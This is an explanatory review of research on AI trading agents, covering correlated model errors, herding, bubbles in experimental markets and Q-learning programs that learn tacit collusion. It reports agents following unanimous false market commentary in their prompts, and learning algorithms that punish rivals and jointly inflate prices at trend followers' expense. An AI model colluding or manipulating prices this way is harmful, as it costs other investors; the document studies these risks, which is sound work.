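variance of average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

The last term shrinks as N grows. The term ρσ² does not, so Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

To estimate it, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained and compared the residuals. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so the average correlation was 0.010 ÷ 0.021, or about 0.48. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

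| Number of models | Variance with a correlation of 0.48 | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Ten models cut the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 27%, compared with 68% if they were independent. Even an unlimited number would do no better than about two independent models. Ross and colleagues checked the formula on groups of two to eight, so the figures for larger groups are extrapolations.

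Kohli extended the formula to a market where some models have many more users than others. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If trading agents were that concentrated, and personal circumstances explained 40% of the variation in their views, millions of agents would hold views as varied as those of 2.0 independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

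### Whether capability or the provider makes models alike

Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of models and found that residuals were more correlated between more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% to 58% of the differences in correlation, depending on the benchmark. Coming from the same company made no measurable difference. They concluded that buying models from several providers does not address the main cause of similarity.

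That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Each of the seven models also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. Ross and colleagues themselves cite a study of more than 350 language models that found about 60% agreement on wrong answers and attributed it to shared architectures.

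The correlation of 0.48 may also overstate how similarly the models reason. All seven saw the same price trends and analysts' views, and the researchers removed only the effect of the gap. If two models both buy a little more because an analyst is optimistic, their residuals are correlated, but two human traders given the same information might also buy more. The experiment had no human traders, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is specific to language models.

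Other evidence suggests that models share some biases. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' scores for the sentiment of financial text had a correlation of 0.78. In the same research, language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Agents with that bias would tend to buy at the same time after prices rise, which could feed a bubble.

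### Good and bad information in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset. Its true value starts at 100, rises to 120 after about a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two-thirds. AI agents trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. After each round:

new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) ÷ number of traders

Tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders. When AI agents did all the trading, it was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most strongly on the gap between price and true value. Its λ, which measures that strength, was about 1.51, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

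This ranking depends on the pricing rule. If every trader uses the same λ and has no residual, each round changes the gap as follows:

new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

When δ is 0.5, a gap of 20 shrinks to about 5 with Gemini's λ and to 8.5 with Sonnet's. In a thinner market where δ is 1.2, both overshoot, Gemini's by 16 and Sonnet's by 8. In that market, the strongest trader would be the most disruptive. Ross and colleagues report that AI participation made peak instability worse even while it improved the average.

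In the next test, every agent's prompt included eight pieces of market commentary in every round. With mixed, generic comments, the agents still beat the noise traders. But when all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high, tracking error rose steeply with the agents' share of trading, reaching five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

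This effect was large partly because the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value. An agent that obeyed would value a share worth 100 at 70 to 80, so large errors were almost certain once the agents believed the commentary. The experiment shows that these models follow a unanimous false claim in their prompt, even when it contradicts the displayed value. It is weaker evidence of how often real news would mislead them, because real commentary is seldom as unanimous as it was over the experiment's 100 rounds.

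The simulation also had no human arbitrageurs who could ignore the commentary and buy cheaply. Under the same pricing rule, if 80% of traders value the asset at 75 and 20% know it is worth 100, and all trade equally strongly, the price settles at:

0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 80

So a small group of sceptics would correct only a fifth of the error. In a real market they could do more by borrowing money or by trading more as the price became more attractive, but their capital would still limit them. The first test had only five runs for each setting, and the test with commentary had only three. Each run used a single family of models, so we can't tell from the simulation whether a mixture would have resisted the false claim. All the agents also started with equal portfolios and tended to run out of cash or shares at the same time, which made them behave more alike.

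### How much agents need to read in common

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied the fraction of documents that the agents had in common. The agents retrieved documents before each decision and added them to the prompt. They all had the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices and the same risk limits, and they could not communicate.

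With no documents in common, the average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04. With all documents in common, it was 0.41. The variance formula shows how much this matters. It implies that N equally variable agents are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.04 are equivalent to about 20 independent traders, but at a correlation of 0.41 they are equivalent to 2.4. Reading the same documents did not consistently make individual agents more profitable, so their owners would have lost little by using different sources.

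The agents' trades became much more alike even though no agent copied another, so Song is using "herding" in its broad sense. The tests ran on past data, so one agent's purchase could not change the price the others saw.

### Retail investors during ChatGPT outages

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looks for the same effect among real investors. If ChatGPT makes private investors act alike, they should act less alike when they can't use it. ChatGPT went down completely 21 times during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The study compares trading in 2,340 stocks during these outages with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

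Retail investors made about 6% fewer trades during the ChatGPT outages, so some of them were probably using it to trade. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% normally. The table shows how other measures changed.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Effective spread | −4.4% |
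| Price impact | −15% |
| Volatility over five minutes | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

The study's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. There is some evidence for this in how prices moved after heavy retail selling. When ChatGPT was available, prices kept falling for some minutes but recovered over the next few days, as one would expect after an overreaction. During outages, this pattern weakened and retail investors went back to trading against recent price moves, which supplies liquidity to others and may explain the narrower spreads.

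The changes in volatility look too large for this explanation alone, because a 6% drop in retail trades would have to remove more than a quarter of the volatility common to the whole market. There were only 21 outages, and a few may have fallen in calm hours by chance. The large number of shares does little to rule this out, because market-wide calm would have affected them all at once. Professionals also lost access to ChatGPT, so retail investors may not account for the whole effect.

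The evidence that opinions became more varied is also indirect. The study infers disagreement from unusually high turnover, which includes trades by institutions. It has no records of what people asked ChatGPT, how ChatGPT answered or which accounts used it. Some investors probably switched to other chatbots, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

Other research has found that ChatGPT benefits individual investors. The study cites earlier work, also based on outages, which concluded that ChatGPT makes retail trading better informed. It also cites evidence that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, investors' portfolios became more volatile and the shares within each portfolio became more correlated with one another. These findings can be compatible, because a chatbot could help each person diversify while making different people's portfolios more alike.

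### Measuring similarity among live agents

The harm from similarity depends on what the traders share. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* reports a simulation in which shared signals mainly made periods of stress last longer, while shared learning methods made them more frequent. Shared risk models had little effect by themselves. When orders moved prices strongly and traders learned quickly, greater similarity reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, because risk limits forced all the traders to cut their positions when volatility rose. By contrast, Kohli found that common risk rules caused much of the market-wide selling, so the result depends on how each model represents liquidity and the risk rules.

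Data from live trading could help to settle this, but there is hardly any. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a herding measure to live trading by AI agents. Suitable measures have existed for decades. One that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny developed for fund managers works like this:

herding measure = |share of traders buying − usual share buying| − difference expected by chance

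Suppose 100 agents trade a share and 70 of them buy, while the average across all shares is 52%. The difference is 18 percentage points, of which chance alone would produce about 4, so the herding measure is 14 points. This measure cannot distinguish copying from shared information or shared reasoning. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to know which accounts belong to agents, which model each agent uses and what it had read, but ordinary order records include none of this.

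In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, began *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project will compare language models and rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a controlled, simulated market. It aims to identify what makes their decisions more or less alike, including under stress, and to test ways of changing their behaviour. It has not yet published any results.

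## Bubbles in experimental markets of language-model traders

A bubble is a period in which an asset trades well above its value, usually because buyers expect to resell it for more. Traders who expect recent gains to continue can start one, and some language models extrapolate from recent gains more strongly than people do. Bubbles are hard to study in real markets because nobody knows an asset's true value, and a high price may turn out to be justified. Economists therefore set up laboratory markets for assets whose value anyone can calculate.

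### The experiment of Smith, Suchanek and Williams

The classic experiment is *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Each trader starts with cash and shares and can trade with the others, usually over 15 periods. Every share pays the same random dividend at the end of each period. In one common version, the dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, or 24 cents on average. After the last dividend the share is worthless. All the traders know these rules, so they can all work out that:

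value = dividends left × average dividend

The share is worth $3.60 at the start and 72 cents when three dividends remain. Paying $2 at that point makes sense only if the buyer expects to resell the share for more, because even three dividends of 60 cents would total only $1.80.

People often made such bets. In 14 of the 22 markets, the price rose above the share's value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common, but still occurred, among traders who had played before. When bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to rise more or fall less in the next, which suggests that people were buying because they expected a gain.

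Some of the traders may not have understood that the asset's value was falling. Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl found in 2012 that bubbles shrank when the instructions described the asset as a share in a gold mine that would run out.

Later versions avoid this problem by keeping the value constant. Cash earns interest at rate r, and after the last round the experimenter buys back each share for a fixed amount K. With an average dividend D and n rounds left:

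value = D/(1 + r) + D/(1 + r)² + … + D/(1 + r)ⁿ + K/(1 + r)ⁿ

If D is 0.7, r is 5%, K is 14 and three rounds remain, the value is 0.667 + 0.635 + 0.605 + 12.094, or 14.00. It is 14 in every other round too, because a dividend of 0.7 on a share worth 14 is a 5% return, the same as on cash.

### Four experiments with language models

Four recent studies used language models as participants in experimental markets. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) and *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) both used the constant-value market with these numbers. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which participants forecast prices but do not trade. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) had agents trade through an order book in roles such as speculator or market maker.

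| Study | Models and agents per market | How the price forms | Measure of mispricing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | 6 models, 20 agents (24 in mixed markets) | Auction, 30 rounds | Average squared gap between price and value | Much smaller errors than in human markets |
| Ouyang and Sui | 14 models, 20 agents (24 in mixed markets) | Auction, 20 rounds | Same | Six models close to value, others up to 11 units off |
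| Saxena and colleagues | 15 models, 6 agents | Average forecast, 50 rounds | Price above five times value for three rounds | Five models produced bubbles |
| Lopez-Lira | GPT-4o, 8 agents | Order book, 15 rounds | Gap between price and value | Underpricing corrected, overpricing not |

### Prices in the auctions

In both auction studies, each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. The agents submit their orders at the same time, and a computer picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose some agents bid for three shares at 16, two at 15 and four at 13, while others offer two at 13 and three at 15. The computer would set the price at 15, where five shares can trade, compared with three at 16 and two at 13. The agents can't borrow or sell short. After each round, they write notes on plans and lessons, which they read in the next round.

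Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each model. The root-mean-square gap between the price and the asset's value of 14 was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Prices were whole numbers, so these gaps are little more than rounding. The average price across 19 human markets was typically about 21 units away from that value.

The agents had enough cash to fund a bubble. With interest and dividends, an average agent that simply held its shares would end with about 618 units of cash, or more than 150 for each of its four shares.

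Henning and colleagues describe the models as generally "textbook-rational", but by their own classification only Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o fit that description. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble and crash. With GPT-3.5, prices rose steadily and did not crash. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below value before recovering. However, the errors were small by human standards, and even GPT-3.5's was only about 5 units.

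Ouyang and Sui found more overpricing. The average price across all their markets rose above 14 in the early rounds and later drifted back, and trading was heaviest near the peak. Six models had typical errors below 0.6, but GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B were off by more than 10. Those two still did better than the average human market in the earlier study.

The studies' results differ most clearly for the two models they have in common. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the typical error was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, about six times what Henning and colleagues found under nearly the same rules.

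### Extrapolation and reluctance to sell at a loss

Ouyang and Sui asked every agent to forecast prices up to ten rounds ahead. If the price had risen 10% in the latest round, agents' forecasts of the return over the longest horizon were about 4 percentage points higher. Older price changes had less influence. The agents extrapolated even though Ouyang and Sui told them in the prompt that the share was always worth exactly 14.

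These forecasts may have been reasonable, since an agent that expected a bubble to continue for a while could be right. As in 1988, an excess of bids over offers predicted a price rise in the next round. A second language model scored the agents' notes for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes much more often mentioned following the trend and buying an overpriced share to resell it, so some agents had apparently identified the bubble.

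The agents also seemed to have a disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Agents with a gain on paper were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ouyang and Sui assumed a purchase price of 14 for the shares that agents received at the start. An agent that had bought nothing since therefore showed a gain exactly when the share was overpriced, which is when a rational trader would sell too. The researchers controlled for the agents' forecasts but not for how overpriced the share was.

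### When forecasts set the price

In the market that Saxena and colleagues used, six agents advise pension funds and earn up to 1,300 points a round for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts determine the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

In the price equation, the 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 while the others forecast 100 earns nothing, because a forecast that misses the price by 7 or more scores zero. Agents do not have the equation, but they soon learn that following the trend earns points.

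The rule pulls prices towards the value of 60, because a forecast 40 above the value produces a price only 38.1 above it. A bubble therefore forms only if forecasts keep rising. In the original experiment, people's forecasts kept rising in five of six markets, and on average the price peaked at about 13 times the value.

o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

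The models that stayed near 60 abandoned that forecast when they traded with different models. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. It began by forecasting 60, then tried to work out how the others were forecasting and followed the trend. It earned 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and bubbles formed and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously, combining the trend with the asset's value in its forecasts. It earned only 320 points, and bubbles formed more slowly. In this market, the agent that predicted the others better made prices less stable.

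### Assigned strategies and overpriced shares

Lopez-Lira's agents had less freedom, because each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy. The study tested whether GPT-4o followed the assigned strategy by varying the share price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's value. Value investors bought below value and sold above it, while momentum traders responded more to recent prices. The agents followed their strategies even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira writes that language models do not pursue profit unless instructed to.

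Two of the markets tested whether agents correct both underpricing and overpricing. The share was worth 28, and its price started at 14 in one market and 56 in the other. Each market had two ordinary investors, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. The price rose towards 28 when it started at 14, but when it started at 56 it was still far too high after 15 rounds.

The choice of agents is a simpler explanation for this result than GPT-4o being worse at recognising overpricing. Two of the eight agents had instructions to believe that prices should be higher, and none had the opposite instruction. The agents also could not sell short, so a sceptic that had sold all its shares could not push the price down further. The result may not be very robust, since a sample prompt in the same study shows a market that opened at 56 and traded at 28 one round later.

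### Instructions that enlarge or shrink bubbles

If agents follow instructions this closely, a few sentences in their prompts might prevent a bubble. Ouyang and Sui tested this for each of the 20 kinds of reasoning by telling every agent in a market either to favor it or to resist it. The table gives five of the results. The study doesn't state the units, but the figures appear to be average prices. If so, the normal level is 16.96, about 3 units too high.

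| Habit | Price when agents lean into it | Price when agents resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Avoiding losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Telling agents not to extrapolate removed about three-quarters of the overpricing, and telling them to believe in a new era nearly tripled it. Stronger loss aversion brought the price closest to 14, so strengthening one bias can offset another. Instructions about herding made no clear difference in either direction.

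Saxena and colleagues also changed the outcome with a prompt. Qwen3-14B produced no bubbles in 40 runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but it produced bubbles in 52% of runs when the prompt encouraged it to look for accelerating trends. Hansen and Lee's agents likewise began to herd once their prompt explained when herding would be profitable.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. Their experiment tested this idea under favourable conditions, because some of the instructions told agents to rely on a constant value that the prompt had already given them. An agent trading a real share would have to estimate that value, and its estimate could be wrong for the same reasons as its forecasts. Every agent in the market also received the same instruction, so the trials do not show how much of the effect would remain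 if only some firms complied while others told their agents to follow the trend.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in pay probably explain much of the difference between the forecasting market and the auctions. Forecasters earn points for agreeing with one another and can't profit by selling an overpriced share, whereas an agent in the auctions makes money by selling a share worth 14 for 20. But both auction studies also paid agents 5 units for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. Over 30 rounds, that could add 515 units to a portfolio that would otherwise end near 675, so those agents also gained from a predictable price, whether or not it matched the share's value.

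Newer models did not always make smaller errors. In Ouyang and Sui's auction, Llama 3.3 70B had a typical error of 0.2, compared with 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5. Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles require models of middling ability, which can spot an accelerating trend but cannot settle on the value. This fits Qwen3-14B, which always produced bubbles with its reasoning switched on and never with it off. It fits o3 less well, because o3 is a strong model and produced a bubble every time. Ouyang and Sui cite work by Cartea and colleagues on a different bubble game, in which more reasoning reduced speculation but did not end it.

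**Prompts and memory** do not clearly explain why Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did so much worse in the second auction study. The second study's prompt stated the value outright, which should have helped. Agents in the first study had to work out the value, but their prompt included a warning that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might lose money. The first study also limited each order to a range around the last price. The second study showed agents only the last three rounds of prices, which might have encouraged them to extrapolate. In the forecasting market, however, changing how many of its own earlier answers an agent could see made little difference. The two studies may also have used different versions of the models, and the first ran only three markets per model, so chance could have affected its results.

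**Knowledge of the experiment** may also influence models, since their training data may describe it. Given only the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could all name the 2008 study that Saxena and colleagues were repeating. Yet when each model traded with copies of itself, o3 always produced bubbles and the other three never did, so recognising the experiment did not determine the result. Recognition could still help an agent, since Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which its prompt did not contain. The 1988 experiment is even more famous, and Ouyang and Sui accept that their models' training data include accounts of it.

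Markets that mix different models are less predictable than markets with a single model. Saxena and colleagues ran a market with six different models 50 times. Bubbles formed in 52% of runs, some after 25 calm rounds, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Henning and colleagues also found a bubble in one of their three mixed markets. Ouyang and Sui found that pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced mispricing, but in some pairs the steadier model joined the bubble. Testing a model only with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave among other models.

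### From the laboratory to real markets

The value of a real share depends on dividends that nobody knows. A standard formula for a company whose dividends grow at a steady rate is:

value = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a dividend of $1 and a required return of 8%, a share is worth $25 if dividends grow by 4% a year and $50 if they grow by 6%. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much. An agent that extrapolates could expect faster growth after a few good years, double its estimate of the share's value and regard the higher price as fair. None of the four experiments can detect this kind of bubble, because their agents had either the value itself or the numbers needed to calculate it. Ross and colleagues' agents traded on a false claim in their prompts about the value, which suggests that the problem is serious.

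Real markets also have defences against bubbles that these experiments leave out. Investors can often sell short, and a professional's agent could search for news, build a financial model or ask a person before buying. These defences don't guarantee a correct price. Lopez-Lira cites an experiment by Weitzel and colleagues in which finance professionals also produced bubbles, especially when a lot of new cash entered the market, and another in which trading experience did not eliminate them, so the bubbles in human experiments aren't just students' mistakes. Professional firms would also tune their agents for profit, and Gemini 3 Flash's success among the Qwen agents shows that an agent can profit by joining a bubble.

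Experimental markets are more useful for comparing models, prompts and mixtures of traders under identical conditions than for estimating how often real bubbles will occur. They can show that a particular model can contribute to a bubble, which a firm would want to know before letting the model trade with its money.

No bubble experiment with the leading models of late 2026 seems to have appeared yet. The newest model in the four studies is Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (September 2026) examined a simpler market, based on a 1962 experiment by Smith, and found that prices settled less reliably with language models than with people. Newer models should easily calculate that a share is worth 14, which would remove confusion as a cause of bubbles, but they would still have a reason to pay 20 if they expected another agent to pay 25.

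## Collusion and price manipulation by learning algorithms

Traders with better information than the rest of the market reduce one another's profits when they compete, because each one's purchases raise the price the others pay. They would earn more if they all bought less. When rivals hold back like this and keep profits above the competitive level, economists call it collusion, or tacit collusion if there is no agreement. People find tacit collusion hard to sustain without talking to one another, but reinforcement-learning traders can end up doing it in simulations without being programmed to.

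### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much total profit each action will bring in each situation, with later profits counting for less. After each trade it updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ, which is below 1, discounts the future. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 12 and the best Q-value in the next situation is 90. If α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 0.95 × 90), or 99.75.

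The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes explores by picking one at random, less often as training goes on. It has no model of the market or of its rivals. Older trials gradually count for less. If α is 0.01, the last 100 trials of an action make up about 63% of its Q-value, so luck never averages out completely.

### What speculators gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into an extended version of a standard trading model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. A new asset trades in each period:

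1. Two speculators learn exactly what the asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell.
2. Noise traders send a random order.
3. A market maker sees only the total of these orders. It sets a price that keeps its own position small and the pricing error low.
4. Other investors, who ignore the news, sell when the price is above its long-run average and buy when it is below.
5. The speculators collect their profits and update their tables.

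Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 contracts the speculators buy. The table shows what they earn.

| Behaviour | Contracts each buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 |
| One breaks the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

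The cartel is more profitable for both, but each can gain by breaking it. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0.75 would mean a profit of $17,500 in the example.

Prices contain less information under a cartel. The price rises by only $6 of the $12 it should, and random orders make up more of what the market maker sees. Liquidity also falls. When speculators hold back, they trade 6,000 contracts on the same news that led them to trade 8,000 before, so each contract signals bigger news. Because the market maker can't tell who sent an order, it reacts more strongly to every contract, even one from someone who just needs cash. In Kyle's original model, where the price is always the market maker's best estimate of value,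 a two-member cartel halves the variance of informed orders relative to random ones and raises the price impact of each contract by about 6%.

### Collusion through punishment

When there was very little noise, the programs reached a collusion score of about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. They used a price-trigger strategy, in which both place small orders until the price moves further than those orders could have moved it. They then trade aggressively for a while, which costs them both money.

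Dou and colleagues tested this by interfering with trained programs. They first added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. An order worth 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on the programs' next trades. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and the reaction then faded. In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the restraint depended on monitoring and punishment.

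The programs have no concept of punishment, and Dou and colleagues explain how training produces it anyway:

1. While both programs explore at random, large orders earn the most on average, so they get the highest Q-values in every situation.
2. As exploration fades, both programs keep placing large orders. Prices move a long way, profits are poor, and the Q-values for situations that follow a large price move fall.
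3. After a modest price move, a large order now leads to one of these unprofitable situations. Its Q-value falls until a small order looks better.
4. Both programs switch to small orders after modest moves and earn more, which confirms the choice. After a large move, large orders still have the highest Q-value, so a deviation sets off a round of aggressive trading.

Collusion through punishment works only if the price reveals what the other speculator did. In the simulations, punishment was the main route to collusion only when the noise traders' combined order was typically no more than about 2% of one speculator's, and few real markets have so little noise trading. This kind of collusion also required many investors who ignore the news. Without them, the market maker infers so much from the speculators' orders that even competing speculators must trade cautiously, and noise dominates the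 price.

### Collusion through bad luck

When there was a lot of noise, the programs stopped reacting to one another's deviations but still earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias they call over-pruning.

If noise traders buy at the same time as the speculators in the example and push the price up another $5, a speculator who bought 4,000 contracts in competition loses $4,000, while one who bought 3,000 in a cartel still makes $3,000. If the noise traders sell instead, the large order does unusually well. The program repeats an action after a lucky result and soon learns its true average, but after a bad loss it avoids the action and never collects the results that would correct its estimate. Large orders have the most variable profits, so the program is most likely to drop them. Two programs with this bias both trade too little,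 which happens to raise both their profits.

Dou and colleagues call punishment "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity". Collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high. In the quiet market, almost all of the two programs' combined profit of 108 came from investors who ignored the news. In the noisy market, noise traders paid about 20 of the programs' profit.

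Some researchers reserve the word collusion for behaviour that programs sustain by punishing rivals that deviate from it. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work by Calvano and colleagues that separates genuine collusion from a spurious kind that results from how programs explore and learn. The distinction affects the remedy, because better training should stop programs from discarding good strategies too early (over-pruning) but may make them more skilled at punishment.

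### Pushing a price past its value

A basic Q-learning program only reacts to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up project with Goldstein and Ji, adds a planning module to the speculators' programs that predicts how today's trades will change later prices. The market includes trend followers and arbitrageurs with limited capital.

Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. The speculators buy together, at an average of $103, until the price reaches $106. Trend followers see the rise and carry the price to $110. The speculators then sell to them at an average of $107, and the price falls back to $104. The speculators make $4 a share, mostly at the trend followers' expense, and the price has moved much more than the news justified.

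Building and unwinding a bubble together is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the other does. Punishment is also weak, because there is little profit to take away if the bubble never forms. The programs nevertheless learned to do it without communicating, using a more complex form of price trigger. They settled on this destabilising strategy when trend following was strong.

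The result therefore depends on having enough trend followers to exploit and too little arbitrage capital to stop the price from rising. Language-model traders could be those trend followers, since many of them extrapolate from recent returns. But if well-funded investors can easily sell short, they could sell at $110 alongside the speculators and reduce the speculators' gains.

### Learning algorithms as market makers

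Market makers could also collude by keeping spreads wide. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) describes an experiment in which two Q-learning market makers quote prices to a million clients in turn. The asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client wants one unit and values it at its true worth plus a random personal amount. Clients buy more often when the asset is worth 4, so the market makers face adverse selection. To break even, they must charge 2.68, which is more than the asset's average value of 2.

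Across 1,000 runs, the final price averaged 4.97 and was above the competitive level every time. Prices fell over about the first 20,000 clients and then stopped falling. The programs had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. They could not have been punishing each other for it, because Colliard and colleagues gave them no record of earlier prices.

If both market makers charge 5.0, they share the sales and each earns 0.30 per client on average. If one charged 4.9 instead, it would get every sale and earn 0.59. But any one client brings in 4.9, 0.9 or nothing, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Through random exploration, an algorithm tries each price only about 90 times. Even a simple average of 90 results would have a typical error of 1.3 ÷ √90, or 0.14, about half the 0.29 gain from charging 4.9. The rival's price also keeps changing during those trials.

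Adverse selection raised the price but made the market makers more competitive. They charged more when clients knew the asset's value, but the increase was smaller than the extra losses, so their profit per trade fell. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to less noisy profits. Informed clients make the largest profits rarer, which reduces the variance of the profit at a price of 4.9 from 2.93 to 1.81 and makes the gain from undercutting easier to learn. They acknowledge that adverse selection also reduces that gain, so this can't be the whole explanation. If the finding holds in real markets, markups would be largest where clients have little private information, which is usually true of small investors.

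The market makers also responded unevenly to changes in risk. When the researchers widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from 4 to 7, the quoted price rose by almost 1 within a few hundred clients. When they narrowed the gap to 1, the price didn't fall. Lower profits reduce the Q-value of the current price until another price has a higher one, but higher profits raise it, so the algorithm keeps quoting the same price.

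The high prices depend on the programs starting with very little information. Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) also found prices above the competitive level with basic Q-learning. They then gave the programs information that any real market-making firm has, by building in the fact that the lowest price wins all the trade and providing minimal information about market prices. With these changes, the programs charged competitive prices.

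### Whether this could happen in live markets

Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion training periods to settle down. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years. A thousand trades a second would shorten the longest case to about eight and a half years, but the market would have to stay the same throughout. In slides discussing the paper, Hao Yang (2025) asked whether anyone would train that long, whether real conditions are stable enough and whether there is enough data.

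Firms can avoid slow learning by training their programs in a simulator first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) does this for an experiment on product prices because Q-learning learns too slowly in a real market. But a program that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself may not cooperate with a program developed by someone else. In their main experiments, Dou and colleagues gave both speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, which is most realistic if several firms buy their algorithms from the same supplier.

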